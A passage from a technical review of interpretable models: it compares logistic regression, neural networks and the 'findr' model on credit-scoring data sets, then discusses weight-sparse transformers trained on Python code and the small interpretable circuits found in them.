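| Data set | Borrowers | Logistic regression | Neural network | findr | Share from coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.527 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.399 |
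| South German | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.957 |
| Vehicle loans | 233,154 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.805 |
| MyHome | 7,000 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 0.935 |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.981 |
| UK credit | 30,000 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.749 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.946 |

On six of the eight data sets, the AUCs of the network and logistic regression are within 0.017 of each other, and logistic regression is ahead twice. Some of these gaps are noise. The Thomas test set has only about 245 applicants, so each AUC on it has a standard error of about 0.04. These results fit Rudin's argument. So do the results of Hammer and colleagues described in the previous section, where logistic regression had a slightly higher average AUC than the penalised network across seven data sets.

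The other two datasets don't fit as well. Out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the network ranks five or six more correctly on the Taiwanese data. On Give Me Some Credit it ranks almost 19 more, a difference that would matter to a lender.

A gap that large may be due more to the form of the features than to the need for a network. Medina-Olivares and colleagues standardised the continuous features, which changes their scale but not their shape. If a few records hold extreme values of a feature, a logistic regression has to keep its coefficient small to avoid absurd predictions for those records, and the feature then has little effect on the other predictions. Taking logarithms or grouping the values into bands solves this, and both are ordinary steps in building a scorecard. The paper doesn't include an additive model, which would have shown how much of the gap comes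 from nonlinear effects of single features and how much from interactions. Until someone runs that comparison on the same splits, the results on the two data sets are evidence against a linear formula in the raw inputs, but not against interpretable models in general.

findr recovers nearly all of the network's advantage, but its coefficients explain least where that advantage is largest. They account for 53% of the variation in scores in Taiwan and 40% on Give Me Some Credit. The team also moved each feature in the direction that its coefficient says is riskier. For the worst feature in Taiwan, this *lowered* the full model's score for 47% of clients. A rejection letter based on that coefficient would be wrong about the direction almost half the time.

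Another check is too lenient. It counts how often the linear part and the full model place a borrower on different sides of a 50% default probability. On the UK data this never happens, but only 4% of those borrowers default, so either model would predict a risk above 50% for hardly any applicant. A lender would refuse applicants at a much lower predicted risk, and at that threshold the network's part could change many decisions.

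Medina-Olivares and colleagues choose between ReLU and two smooth activation functions by tuning. With ReLU, all of findr is piecewise linear, because subtracting a linear function from a piecewise linear one leaves it piecewise linear. A lender could then unwrap findr and take the reasons for a decision from the exact local coefficients, which include the network's contribution. Medina-Olivares and colleagues don't unwrap findr or count its local models.

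The team plots the results of CatBoost, a well-known version of boosted trees, and reports that its own models typically come close to CatBoost when trained without the fairness penalty.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore lack the evidence a bank would need when considering a penalised ReLU network. Schwartz and colleagues compare additive models with boosted trees but include no network. Medina-Olivares and colleagues include networks but no additive models, and they tune dropout and an L2-type penalty, neither of which produces a short list of formulas. Neither group plots AUC against the number of local models. On most of these data sets, a penalised ReLU network would have little room to beat logistic regression, so the case for using one would depend on its accuracy on data like Taiwan's.

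### Sparse weights in language models

Text and program code have no features like "missed payments", so they fall outside Rudin's conditions. A logistic regression on raw text can't write a program, so the question is how much of its ability a transformer keeps without most of its connections.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Unlike an L1 penalty, this method limits the number of nonzero weights directly and doesn't shrink the ones that remain.

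These models contain attention and smooth activation functions, so they have no regions with exact linear formulas. The team measured simplicity by the size of a circuit, the part of the model that a task needs. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well when every other node is frozen at its average value. The score is the average number of connections across the 20 circuits.

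At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at each opening quotation mark. The first indicates the presence of a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

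A test on nested lists is more convincing than the circuit's small size, because it checked a prediction that could have been wrong. The circuit for closing brackets measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake.

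Gao and colleagues also plot the trade-off as a curve of loss against circuit size. When the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves the whole curve. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. It spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer of them. This resembles the advice for tabular networks to start large and then simplify.

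The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which comparisons at equal loss don't show. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from scattered zeros. The team expects that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, and found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. A thousandfold increase in computation might be tolerable for a credit network with a few thousand weights, but it is infeasible for a leading language model.

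The explanations also cover very little of what even these small models do. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of tasks and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

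To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This method avoids retraining the dense model, but the sparse model's circuits are then a post-hoc explanation of the dense model that someone has to check.
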